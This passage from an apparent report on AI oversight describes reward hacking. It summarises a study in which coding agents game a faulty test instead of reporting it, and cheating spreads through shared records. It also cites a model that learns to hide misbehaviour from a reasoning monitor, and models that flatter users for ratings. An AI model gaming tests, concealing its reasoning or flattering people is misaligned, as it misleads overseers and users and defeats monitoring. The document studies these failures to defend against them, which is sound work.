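Agents that read one another's work can pass on bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

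Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could read the latest code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Part of the gap between the two groups may reflect differences between problems, if agents were more likely to cheat on some than on others and this produced clusters of cheaters.

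Vaid's controlled tests give cleaner evidence of influence. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% in one newer OpenAI model, and from 44% to 96% in another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its record contained an accepted cheat.

Ordinary monitoring could easily miss this. The cheats pass the visible tests, so the measured success rate rises as cheating spreads, and a safety test of one agent working alone would mostly find honest behaviour. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats but left them in the record, 34% of the agents that then read the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12%, compared with 30% without them, but worked much less well once a cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record.

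The effect depended largely on context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This supports removing cheats from the record and restarting the affected agents, although Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat stops the spread.

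### Which signals justify rollback, review or retraining

A plausible sign of harm soon after a release justifies a rollback if the earlier version worked well and is still compatible with the rest of the system. Anthropic rolled back one of its changes for Sonnet 4 without having reproduced the fault on that model. OpenAI's testers gave the company enough reason to hold the GPT-4o update for further review. A rollback could be automatic when scores on fixed prompts fall by more than a tolerance set in advance, provided that the old and new versions run side by side with the same judge and settings.

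An alarm from model equality testing or from an internal trait reading justifies only a review, because harmless changes can trigger either one. A rise in complaints that no known change explains also justifies only a review, but that review should start quickly and cover the serving software as well as the model. If the system is an agent, the overseer should pause the task and examine the agent's memory before replacing the model. Reminders and activation limits can reasonably run automatically during a conversation, since the overseer can easily undo them.

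None of these signals is enough on its own to justify automatic retraining. Most show that behaviour has changed but don't provide a better answer to train on. Training on a monitor's verdicts can also make the monitor unreliable. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent.

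User ratings and passed tests can be used to train a model, but the model can raise its ratings by flattering users and pass tests by cheating. Cursor's reported gains suggest that frequent retraining can still be worthwhile. But each new version has to pass tests that aren't part of the reward, such as hidden checks on finished code. A person should review any update that improves the rewarded score but not the results of those tests.
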